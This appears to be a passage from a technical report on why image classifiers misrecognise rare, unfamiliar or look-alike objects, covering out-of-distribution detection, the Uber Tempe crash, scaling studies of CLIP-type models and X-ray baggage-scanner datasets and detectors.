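The simplest method rejects a picture when its top softmax probability is below a cut-off. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It would accept both pictures in the softmax example, but in practice it does better than chance, because classifiers tend to give lower top probabilities to outliers, which are pictures that belong to none of the trained classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the probability is misleading on its own, since classifiers are often confident about outliers too. It is more useful for ranking pictures. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as hard to beat.

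Another method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier on a large collection of unlabelled outliers as well as on the known classes. For outliers, the loss penalises the classifier for giving any class more probability than the others. With three classes, this part of the loss is lowest (1.10) when each gets a third of the probability. If the classifier gives an outlier probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, this part is 1.84, so training pushes the probabilities closer together. Other versions train the energy score to separate outliers from pictures of the known classes, or add an extra class for outliers.

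Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10. They set each cut-off to catch 95% of the outliers and counted how many known pictures the system wrongly rejected. On average across six collections of outliers, the softmax baseline rejected 52.5% of known pictures, while five methods trained on outliers rejected 14.6% to 15.0%.

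This is a large improvement, but a developer has to choose the training outliers without knowing what objects will appear when the system is in use. Scheirer and colleagues point out that nobody can collect a good sample of everything that is not the object of interest. A detector trained to reject landscapes and furniture may still classify a hairdryer as a gun.

### Abstaining with a guaranteed error rate

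A developer can also choose a cut-off that guarantees a limit on the chance of rejecting a real gun as unfamiliar. Suppose the limit is 5%. The developer calculates the energy scores of 99 gun pictures not used in training and sets the cut-off at the fifth lowest score. If the next gun picture comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the cut-off is therefore 5 in 100, however good or bad the network is.

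This is the idea behind conformal prediction, the approach used in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, the 2026 paper that described CLIP's scoring. Conformal methods usually return a set of labels that contains the right one at least 95% of the time. A system that abstains whenever the set has more than one label will then give a wrong answer for at most 5% of all pictures. But if it abstains on 80% of the pictures, up to a quarter of the answers it gives could be wrong.

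The guarantee fails under distribution shift, because the new pictures no longer come from the same source as the 99. It also doesn't cover an object outside the list, since no set of listed labels can contain the right answer. Finally, it holds only on average, so if one type makes up 2% of all guns, the system could reject every gun of that type and still meet the guarantee.

A separate guarantee for the rare type needs at least 19 pictures of it. With only 18, a new gun of that type has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of scoring lower than all of them, so the only cut-off guaranteed to keep the chance of rejecting it to 5% or less is one that rejects nothing.

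### Look-alikes are too familiar to reject

All these methods reject objects that look unfamiliar, but a look-alike resembles an object the classifier knows. A thermometer with a pistol grip might score 6 for "gun", 2 for "phone" and 1 for "umbrella", which gives a softmax probability of 98% for "gun" and an energy score of 6.0. If the first picture in the softmax example, with an energy score of 4.2, showed a real gun, any energy cut-off high enough to reject the thermometer would reject that gun too.

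Outliers are harder to catch when they resemble the known classes. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, trained a classifier on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. To catch 95% of the outliers, it had to reject 7.6% of the pictures from known classes when the outliers were house numbers from SVHN, and 51.7% when they were small photographs of other animals and objects from CIFAR-100. A thermometer shown to a gun classifier is more like the CIFAR-100 case.

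The lack of a "none of these" answer is a poor explanation for why Google's service labelled a thermometer a gun. The service scores each label separately, so it didn't have to choose one, and it returned "gun" because that label's score was high. Training on labelled thermometers addresses the mistake more directly than adding a "none of these" answer. So does adding "thermometer" to a detector that accepts any class name as text, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

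Even a classifier that can answer "none of these" will not reject a disguised weapon if it closely matches a harmless class. The lack of that answer best explains errors on objects that resemble nothing on the list, because a closed-set classifier must still give them one of its labels.

### Rare classes look like outliers

A rare known class has the opposite problem, because the classifier has seen few pictures of it and so tends to give it low scores and spread-out probabilities, much like those of an outlier. Wang and colleagues measured the effect by training each method twice, once on the full CIFAR-10 and once on a version in which the largest class had 100 times as many pictures as the smallest. The table shows the percentage of known pictures rejected when the system catches 95% of outliers, and the accuracy on known pictures before any rejection.

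| Method | Rejected, balanced training | Rejected, long-tailed training | Accuracy, balanced training | Accuracy, long-tailed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 52.5 | 66.1 | 93.5 | 72.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 14.6 | 34.8 | 92.8 | 73.3 |
| Energy score with training outliers | 14.8 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| Extra class for outliers | 15.0 | 29.0 | 91.4 | 66.4 |

With outlier exposure, wrongly rejected pictures more than doubled. The long-tailed version has only about a quarter as many pictures, so some of the increase may come from less data rather than from the imbalance. But a map of the network's features suggests that the rare classes were affected most. Horses and ships, which were rare in training, overlapped heavily with the outliers, while the more common aeroplanes and cars were separate from them.

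Logit adjustment, the most durable remedy for class imbalance, did not help here. Adding it to outlier exposure only moved the rejection rate from 34.8% to 34.9%, and re-weighting raised it to 37.1%. This is probably because neither remedy gives the network new pictures that would help it distinguish a rare ship from an outlier.

Wang and colleagues therefore changed the features. Their training loss pulls pictures of the same rare class together and pushes them away from outliers, but leaves the common classes alone. A separate last layer, trained with logit adjustment, then assigns the label. Compared with outlier exposure, this raised accuracy on known pictures from 73.8% to 77.1%, but lowered the rejection rate only from 34.7% to 33.4%.

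Later methods do better on small pictures. Feng and colleagues found that the confusion runs both ways, since classifiers mistake rare known objects for outliers and also mistake outliers for common classes. They choose training outliers according to whether these resemble common classes, rare classes or neither. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a pretrained network, link each picture to the pictures most like it, and let linked pictures share features. These are the reported rejection rates, in per cent:

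| Method | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 33.4 | 67.4 | 87.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | 27.7 | 62.9 | 73.0 |
| Udayangani and colleagues | 10.6 | 50.3 | 82.4 |

The 10.6% should be treated with caution. Udayangani and colleagues define the measure the other way round, as the share of outliers accepted when the system accepts 95% of known pictures. But they list Wang and colleagues' figures unchanged, so it is unclear whether the two sets of figures are comparable. Their method also compares each test picture with others in the same test, whereas a camera at a door may have to judge one object at a time. Finally, pretraining may have made the rare classes more familiar than their few training pictures suggest. Pretraining alone did not produce the gain, though, because the pretrained network had a rate of 36.4% without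 the links between pictures.

On ImageNet-LT, where the outliers come from a thousand other classes in the same larger collection, even the best of these methods rejected 73% of known pictures. Wang and colleagues' method still rejected 62% of them when it had to catch only 80% of the outliers instead of 95%. Feng and colleagues' result was only one percentage point better than that of an older method designed for balanced data, although their classifier labelled known pictures more accurately (46% against 39%).

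Medical researchers also need to tell a rare known disease from an unknown one. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) combines three classifiers, trained with no logit adjustment, the normal amount and twice that amount, with a fourth that only separates known pictures from outliers. The researchers report that, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of known pictures, this method lowered the share of outliers accepted by 8.45% for pictures of the retina, 13.02% for skin and 36.90% for bowel tissue. These averages include both easy outliers, such as everyday photographs, and hard ones, such as diseases missing from the training data, so they do not show how much the method improved on the hard cases, which are the closest to a look-alike in a security queue.

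For a weapon detector, the effect of rejection depends on what happens to the rejected item. If the system treats "unknown" as harmless, it will let a rare pistol through. If it sends unknown items to a person, that person may recognise the pistol but will also have to examine many ordinary objects.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 involved a system that could answer "none of these". On the evening of 18 March, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (an unknown object), but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

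| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
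| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to travel along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, which would have shown that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new prediction, the system used that label's goal and predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

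The answer "other" made matters worse, because the system gave unknown objects no goal. It assumed that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the system gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still have predicted that she would cross, but only from her measured speed, and only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

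The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 45 miles per hour and was about 74 metres (243 feet) from the point of impact. Stopping from that speed takes roughly 42 metres within the system's own limits on braking. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but did not brake for another second because Uber, worried about false alarms, had built in a delay. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

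The labels were only one cause of the crash. The human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its operators. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company told investigators that the revised system would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own estimate, made after its engineers had studied the crash. Keeping the earlier positions is still a sound change, because a system can use them to follow a moving object that it cannot classify.

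## Do more data and larger models remove the errors?

An alternative to these remedies is to train a larger model on more pictures. If classifiers misrecognise objects mainly because the objects are rare, this should eventually work, since a collection ten times as large will contain about ten times as many unusual pistols. If the errors come from resemblance, wrong labels or shortcuts, more data and a larger model should remove only some of them. Researchers generally agree that larger models trained on more data make fewer mistakes overall, but they disagree about which mistakes remain and how much data it would take to remove them.

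### Accuracy and the number of pictures

CLIP and similar models learned from web pictures with captions instead of class labels, so it is hard to tell how many pistols their training data contained. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) estimated such counts for 4,029 concepts, including kinds of fish, places and activities. The researchers counted a picture only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They did this for collections of 3 million to 400 million pictures and compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on those collections.

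Average accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures of the concept and $b$ is the percentage points of accuracy gained with each tenfold increase in $n$. If $b$ were 10, raising accuracy on a concept from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as many pictures.

Models might recognise common concepts better only because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, the researchers used a model trained on a collection of 200 million pictures after removing the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. Accuracy was substantially lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of the number of times a concept appeared in the training data. The same pattern appeared in models trained on 30 million artificially generated pictures, which had a very different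 mix of concepts.

The line describes averages over many concepts with similar counts, so a particular class may lie well above or below it. It also compares different concepts within one collection, whereas the dispute about scale is about what happens to the same concept as the collection grows. If the line did hold for a growing collection, multiplying every count by ten would add $b$ points to every concept, and the gap between rare and common concepts would stay the same until the common ones approached 100%.

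Collecting more web pictures does not much change how often each concept appears, either. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept counts in different collections were strongly correlated (0.63 to 0.97), although engineers had gathered and filtered the collections differently. In every collection, more than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent. Captions are another problem, because in 5% to 36% of the pairs they shared no recognised concept with the picture.

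### A test of 290 rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues then picked the 290 concepts with the lowest counts across all the collections, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They downloaded 130,000 test pictures, checked the labels by hand, and named the test "Let It Wag!". All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points.

The gap was smaller for larger models. Among these, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. On that trend, if one model scored 70% on ImageNet and 50% on the rare concepts, another that scored 90% on ImageNet would score about 82% on the rare concepts, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 8. This is the best evidence in these results that scale helps rare objects in particular, though the trend may not hold beyond existing models.

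However, the test doesn't separate rarity from resemblance. A wormsnake is rare on the web, but it also looks like many other small brown snakes, and the tropical kingbird has close relatives that only birdwatchers can tell apart. Rare names tend to belong to narrow categories, which have more look-alikes, so resemblance may account for part of the 20 points.

### The night snake and the right name

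Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted only captions but matched names more carefully. A caption may call a sneaker a "running shoe" or a "trainer", so they asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept and searched for all of them. They then used another language model to discard captions in which the name meant something else, such as "tiger shark" in a search for tigers.

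These counts also correlated strongly with accuracy. CLIP models got 60% to 80% of ImageNet's test pictures right overall, but less than 10% in more than ten classes. These included the night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet classes in the captions. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading chatbot at the time, did not recognise it either.

The web may not have enough pictures to fix this. MetaCLIP is a later model of the same type, and its developers tried to balance its training set by searching for 500,000 phrases and keeping at most 20,000 pictures for each. According to Parashar and colleagues, more than half of the phrases had fewer than 50 pictures.

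Their own remedy adds no new pictures. It has two steps:

1. Replace each class name with the synonym that occurs most often in the captions. For example, "ATM" is ten times as common as "cash machine".
2. Retrieve 500 pictures per class from the model's own training data, train a new last layer on them without changing the features, and combine it with the classifier from the first step.

The table shows average percentage accuracy over nine datasets. "Rare" means the 20% of classes in each dataset with the lowest counts. LAION-2B has about five times as many pictures as LAION-400M.

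| Training collection | Method | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Original names | 65.7 | 52.5 |
| LAION-400M | Common synonyms | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| LAION-400M | Synonyms and retrieved pictures | 72.5 | 56.0 |
| LAION-2B | Original names | 68.6 | 58.4 |
| LAION-2B | Common synonyms | 69.8 | 61.8 |
| LAION-2B | Synonyms and retrieved pictures | 76.2 | 63.6 |

With LAION-400M, changing only the class names raised accuracy on rare classes by 4.4 points. The model must already have been able to recognise some of these objects under a different name, because only the original name was rare. Anyone using a CLIP-type model to look for weapons should therefore try several names for each type before concluding that the model cannot recognise it.

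The retrieved pictures helped because the features contained information that the text-based labels had not used, much as Kang and colleagues found when they retrained only the last layer. But the common classes improved more, so the gap between common and rare classes widened from 13.2 to 16.5 points. The rare classes still did worse when the new last layer was trained on the same number of pictures for every class. Their features may be poorer because the original training included few pictures of them, or the classes themselves may be harder to tell apart. This experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

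More training data helped rare classes more than common ones. With the original names, the larger collection added 5.9 points for rare classes and 2.9 for common ones. At that rate, raising the rare classes from 58.4% to 90% would take a collection more than 5,000 times the size of LAION-2B, or over ten trillion pictures. This estimate is only rough, because two collections are too few to establish a rate and the model was a small version of CLIP. It suggests that adding more data of the same kind, without larger models or better training methods, would be a slow way to fix the problem.

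### Equal numbers of pictures, unequal accuracy

If rarity were the whole explanation, a classifier trained on the same number of pictures for every class should be about equally accurate on all of them. ImageNet comes close to this, with roughly a thousand training pictures for each class. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, sorted its classes into thirds according to how well a ResNet-50 recognised them, and tested two other networks on the same thirds. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

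| Network | Easy third | Middle third | Hard third | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 100 | 16 |
| ResNet-101 (larger) | 94.1 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 100 | 16 |
| ViT-B (newer design, pretrained) | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 100 | 20 |

The ResNet-50's best class was "ostrich" and its worst was "screen". With only 50 test pictures per class, 16% means eight correct answers, and the highest and lowest scores among a thousand classes are partly due to luck. The results for each third of the classes are more reliable. ViT-B has a different design and training, yet its accuracy was still 26.5 points lower on the classes where the ResNet-50 had done poorly.

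Cui and colleagues then asked whether the features or the last layer caused the differences. On long-tailed data the last layer is partly to blame, because its weights are larger for common classes. On ImageNet the weights were already about the same size for every class. The researchers ran two further checks:

- They discarded the last layer and labelled each test picture by a vote among the 20 training pictures with the most similar features.
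- They trained networks with a fixed last layer, whose sets of weights were all the same size and equally far apart.

Large differences between classes remained in both cases, so the features were the main cause. When all classes are the same size, logit adjustment subtracts the same amount from every score, so it cannot help. Re-weighting the loss in favour of the hard classes raised their accuracy by 2.0 points, but lowered accuracy on the easy third of classes by 1.4 points and overall accuracy from 77.8% to 77.6%.

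A short calculation connects poor features to poor accuracy. Once training has settled, the probabilities that a classifier gives to a label add up, over the whole training set, to the number of pictures with that label. Suppose 1,000 of the pictures show screens. If the probabilities of "screen" on all the other pictures add up to 300, those on the screen pictures add up to 700, an average of 70%. If classes are the same size, the classifier must therefore do worse on the pictures of a class whose label it often gives to other objects. Cui and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet, where most of the confusion was among the hard classes themselves.

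Some of the gap in accuracy between classes comes from ImageNet giving a single label to pictures that contain several objects. When the researchers accepted any correct label, accuracy on the worst class rose from 16% to 45%, still well below the 100% on the best class.

Hard classes also vary more. An ostrich looks much the same in most photographs, while "velvet" includes bags, dresses and clothes for pets. A thousand pictures of velvet may contain only a few of each kind. Equal class sizes therefore rule out class size as the cause, but not a shortage of examples within a class. *Unveiling Class Disparities with Spectral Imbalance* (2024) gives further evidence that the features matter. In 11 pretrained networks, statistics on the spread of each class's features could predict which classes would do worse, without testing the networks on them.

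A better test of resemblance uses classes that look alike and have equal numbers of photographs. The supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* includes a dataset of 102 aircraft types with 100 photographs each. A ResNet-50 trained only on these photographs scored 91.2% on its best type and 9.0% on its worst. Adding data by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet raised these scores to 100% and 39.3%, which still left a gap of more than 60 points. On a dataset of 101 foods, the same change lowered accuracy on the worst class from 55.2% to 48.4%.

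Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, measure how many errors involve look-alikes. Given a list of 102 flower names, a version of CLIP chose the right one for 75.2% of pictures. The researchers then cut the list to five for each picture, keeping the right name and the four wrong ones that a similar model rated most likely. Accuracy rose only to 78.3%. Removing 97 of the 101 wrong names therefore eliminated just an eighth of the errors, and in nearly all the rest CLIP chose one of four close alternatives. This doesn't show why CLIP confused them, since training on more pictures of each flower might have prevented the errors.

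### Tests of newer models

CLIP and ResNet-50 are now old. Newer multimodal models combine an image encoder, which turns a picture into features, with a large language model that answers in words. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure how well these models recognise rare or similar things, though most of the models tested are at least a generation behind the newest.

*FishNet++* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) identified 17.9% of pictures of frequent fish species and 1.2% of pictures of rare ones. The benchmark has descriptions of 35,133 species, so the task is much harder than telling a pistol from a phone. The rarity explanation predicts the drop on rare species. But GPT-4o also failed on more than four-fifths of the pictures of frequent species, and many fish look alike, so rarity may not be the only cause.

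Everyday objects give a better picture of these models, partly because some of their apparent mistakes come from bad labels. Kisel and colleagues tested several of them in March 2026 on the 625 ImageNet classes they had relabelled. The table compares accuracy under the old and new labels, in per cent:

| Model | Type | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (38 billion parameters) | Multimodal | 64.3 | 72.6 |
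| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | Multimodal | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Multimodal | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version tested) | Matches pictures with text | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1 | 90.0 |

Correcting the test labels reduced GPT-4o's deficit against EVA-02 from 13.7 points to 7.7. Much of the original deficit therefore came from labelling errors, which more data or a larger model would not have fixed. The researchers left out most wildlife classes because they are too hard for non-experts to label, yet rarity and resemblance probably matter most in those classes.

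In the same study, Kisel and colleagues tested the effect of look-alikes by giving the models four possible answers for each picture. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points lower when the wrong answers were ones that EVA-02 tended to confuse with the right one than when they were random. Both versions used the same pictures, with equally rare objects, so the loss must come from how similar the alternatives were. Rarity may still play a part, because a model that has learned little about an object can often rule out random alternatives but not similar ones.

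A larger language model does not necessarily help either, because the complete model may fail to use distinctions that its image encoder already captures. In February 2026 Ghosh and colleagues published tests of 15 open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Molmo and Qwen2-VL, using the five-answer format on flowers, pets, food and ImageNet. Molmo got 68.4% right, while its image encoder, a CLIP model, got 86.7% on its own. Qwen2-VL, the best of the 15, was still 4.6 points behind its encoder.

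Ghosh and colleagues also trained versions of an older model, LLaVA, with different language models and image encoders. A better language model raised accuracy on these tests by 7.5 points on average. A better image encoder added 4.5 points, provided that the model was first trained on captions. Adjusting the language model during the caption training, instead of only its connection to the image encoder, added 5.5 points. The better encoder had been trained on different pictures, so some of its gain may come from more examples of particular flowers or dogs. The other two changes raised accuracy without any new pictures.

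Yu, Xie and colleagues published the most recent of these tests in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (June 2026). It assesses multimodal models of GPT-5.4's generation using 1.01 million questions about 280,000 pictures of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and other subjects. The researchers conclude that current models are still inadequate at telling similar categories apart and lag behind systems designed for this purpose.

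Yu and colleagues' benchmark tests a model's features separately from its answers. If the features separate two types but the model gives the wrong name, it lacks knowledge or a link between the picture and the name. If the features do not separate them, the model cannot reliably name them from the picture. Both kinds of failure occurred. The models described visible details better than they named the category those details imply. In specialised fields such as remote sensing, the models' main problem was understanding what a picture showed, rather than telling pictures apart. Misleading text in the question also overrode the evidence in the picture more easily than changes to the picture did.

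Newer models seem to cope better with unusual versions of familiar objects, such as the toys and drawings in the relabelling study by Volkov and colleagues. But none of these tests was designed to measure firearm recognition, so their results on fish, flowers and aircraft cannot show how often a current model would miss a rare pistol or mistake a thermometer for one. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may also do better on all of these tests.

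### How to separate rarity from resemblance

Neither rarity nor resemblance can explain all the errors. Accuracy was very low in the smallest classes of ImageNet-LT, which are small because many of their ImageNet pictures were deleted, and deleting pictures did not make the objects look more alike. On the full ImageNet, accuracy still differed by tens of percentage points between classes of about the same size. It is unclear whether enough pictures would also teach a classifier to tell look-alikes apart.

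An experiment could answer this by varying both causes in one training set. Researchers would choose 100 classes that have a close look-alike on the list and 100 that do not. They would pick half of each group at random to have 20 training pictures per class and give the other half 1,000. A second run would swap these numbers, so that no class was rare in both runs. The test would use the same number of pictures for every class. The accuracies in this table are invented, to show what each answer would look like:

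| If this is true | No look-alike, 20 pictures | No look-alike, 1,000 pictures | Look-alike, 20 pictures | Look-alike, 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rarity matters | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Only resemblance matters | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Both matter, and more pictures cure both | 40% | 80% | 15% | 78% |
| Both matter, but more pictures cure only rarity | 40% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

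Existing studies cover parts of this design. ImageNet-LT varies the number of pictures but not the resemblance between classes. Kisel and colleagues varied the similarity of the wrong answers but not the training data. Sarkar's experiment with generated shapes combined two faults in one training set, but they were a shortage and a shortcut.

For weapon detection, the classes could include harmless objects that resemble a pistol, such as drills and hairdryers, and others that do not, such as books and bottles. Training on 20, 100, 500 and 1,000 pictures per class would show whether accuracy on the drills and hairdryers was still rising at 1,000. If it was, buying more photographs would be worthwhile. If it had levelled off well below the accuracy on books and bottles, the developer would do better to spend the money on sharper images or a different kind of sensor.

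## Do baggage scanners recognise unfamiliar and disguised weapons?

Baggage scanners use X-rays, which record the inside of a bag instead of its surface. Detectors trained on these images often score well on public tests. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten detectors on six public datasets. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, reached an AP of 90.1 out of 100 on SIXray, a collection of scans from subway stations.

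Critics object to the scores developers cite, like this one, because researchers train and test these detectors on the same short list of items, and the most dangerous weapon may not be on it. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *OneFocus* that such detectors "exhibit limited generalization to unseen contraband types". They say this to introduce their own model, but the objection is sound, because even a high score on listed items doesn't show that a detector can recognise unlisted ones.

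### How an X-ray image of a bag forms

A scanner sends X-rays through the bag and measures how much comes out on the other side. If the intensity going in is $I_0$, the intensity coming out is

$$P = I_0\, e^{-\mu x}$$

where $x$ is the thickness of the object and $\mu$ measures how strongly its material absorbs X-rays. The product $\mu x$ is called the optical depth. Where two objects overlap, the rays pass through both, so their optical depths add up. Suppose one object lets through half of the rays (an optical depth of 0.69) and another lets through a quarter (1.39). Where they overlap, the optical depth is 2.08 and an eighth gets through. In a photograph the nearer object would hide the other. In an X-ray image both can show, but neither has its usual brightness.

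A thin piece of one material can block as much of an X-ray beam as a thick piece of another, so both appear in the same shade of grey. Many scanners therefore measure at two X-ray energies. The ratio of absorption at the two energies differs between materials, so the scanner can use a look-up table to give each type of material a colour.

An object's outline depends on the angle of the scan. Some scanners take a second view from another angle. Computed tomography (CT) combines many cross-sections into a three-dimensional picture, which makes overlapping objects easier to separate. According to Cani and colleagues, CT is slower and much more expensive, and most scanners in use still produce flat images, usually from one direction.

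X-ray imaging changes which objects look alike. The thermometer that Google labelled a gun has a pistol's outline, but an X-ray image would also show its battery and circuit board. It would not show skin colour or surface decoration. But objects that are easy to tell apart in a photograph can look similar in an X-ray, and several harmless objects can overlap to form an outline that none of them has alone. A disguise hides less of a weapon from a scanner, which records more than the outer form, but this helps only if the detector or the person at the screen can interpret what is inside.

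Outlines alone are a poor guide to weapons in a crowded bag. *DERA* (Michael, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) added a standard edge filter, which marks every sharp change in brightness, to an existing detector. The detector's AP on the PIDray dataset barely changed, from 72.1 to 72.2, and the boxes it drew around objects became less precise. The filter responded to harmless objects and parts of the luggage as well as to weapons. When the network instead learned which edges to use, AP rose to 74.5.

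### What the public datasets contain

The best-known datasets come from scans at real checkpoints. SIXray comes from subway stations, and OPIXray contains cutting tools covered to different degrees by other objects. *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection* (Tao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) presents HiXray, a set of airport scans labelled by professional inspectors. *PIDray* (2022) describes a dataset that includes deliberately hidden items. MMXray (Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines real and synthetic images with written descriptions.

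| Dataset | Classes | Images with a listed item | Images divided by classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray | 6 | 8,929 | 1,488 |
| OPIXray | 5 | 8,885 | 1,777 |
| HiXray | 8 | 45,364 | 5,671 |
| PIDray | 12 | 47,677 | 3,973 |
| MMXray | 28 | 52,124 | 1,862 |

The last column gives only an average. Some classes are much smaller than others, and one image can show several items. HiXray, for example, has 2.27 listed items per image.

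HiXray contains no guns or knives. Its "prohibited items" are laptops, tablets, phones, chargers, water, cosmetics and lighters, so a high score on it is little evidence that a detector can find weapons. SIXray, PIDray and MMXray each have a single class for guns. MMXray divides knives into seven classes and cleavers into two, but none of the three datasets labels unusual pistols separately. A detector could miss most pistols of an unusual type with little effect on its gun score.

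SIXray is the most realistic of the five in one respect, because only 0.8% of its 1,059,231 images were originally labelled as containing a prohibited item. A later team searched the roughly one million images marked as harmless and found another 2,578 that contained a listed item, so more than a fifth of the images now known to contain one had been mislabelled as harmless. In PIDray's test set, by contrast, every image contains a prohibited item, so the set can't measure how often a detector wrongly flags a harmless bag.

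### Do rare and thin items score lowest?

Cani and colleagues ran every detector using the same procedure. The table gives AP averaged over each dataset's classes, and lists the classes the researchers name as easiest and hardest. The CLCXray dataset contains cutting tools and liquid containers, and EDS contains everyday objects scanned on three machines.

| Dataset | YOLOv8 | Best of ten detectors | Easiest class | Hardest class |
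|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray | 90.1 | 90.6 | Gun | Wrench |
| PIDray | 89.7 | 90.2 | Wrench | Gun |
| OPIXray | 86.8 | 92.8 | Scissors | Straight knife |
| HiXray | 84.5 | 85.7 | Laptop | Lighter |
| CLCXray | 73.3 | 77.2 | Knife | Glass bottle |
| EDS | 54.7 | 65.3 | Laptop | Knife |

The gun is the easiest class in SIXray and the hardest in PIDray, while the wrench is the other way round. The class "knife" also appears in both columns. An item's class alone therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to find. The difficulty may depend on the scanner, the contents of the bags or which guns the collectors scanned.

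These results provide little evidence about how rarity affects recognition. Cani and colleagues found no clear link between a dataset's size and its scores, but the six datasets differ in so many ways that size could still matter. It would be most useful to compare common and rare classes within one dataset. However, SIXray's rarest class, "hammer", has no score, as Cani and colleagues list only the other five classes as supported.

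Thin items are also hard to judge because the AP figures above use a different measure from the one the researchers used to pick the easiest and hardest classes. The figures count a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted box and the annotator's box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover. The researchers picked the classes by a stricter measure, which averages AP over ten required levels of this overlap, from 50% to 95%.

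Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size but three pixels too far to one side. If the object is 100 pixels wide and 100 tall, the overlap is 9,700/10,300, or 94%. If it is 10 pixels wide and 100 tall, the overlap is 700/1,300, or 54%, which passes only the lowest of the ten levels. A detector can therefore find a straight knife and still score poorly on it. The gap between the two measures is largest on OPIXray, where YOLOv8 scored 86.8 at 50% overlap and 41.3 on the stricter measure. A three-pixel error matters little at a checkpoint, where someone will look at the marked item anyway.

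Small size is a more consistent disadvantage. Michael and colleagues report the stricter AP measure for their finished detector, DERA, separately for objects of different sizes. An object is small if its area in the image is below 32 × 32 pixels and large if it is at least 96 × 96.

| Dataset | Small | Medium | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDray | 14.0 | 61.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 |
| CLCXray | 31.6 | 39.4 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
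| STCray | 7.5 | 15.1 | 16.7 | 11.7 |

Part of this gap must also come from the difficulty of drawing a precise box around a small object. Cani and colleagues found the same trend with all ten of their detectors. (They list every object in PIDray's test set as small, which cannot be squared with DERA's scores for larger ones, so their sizes for that dataset are probably wrong.)

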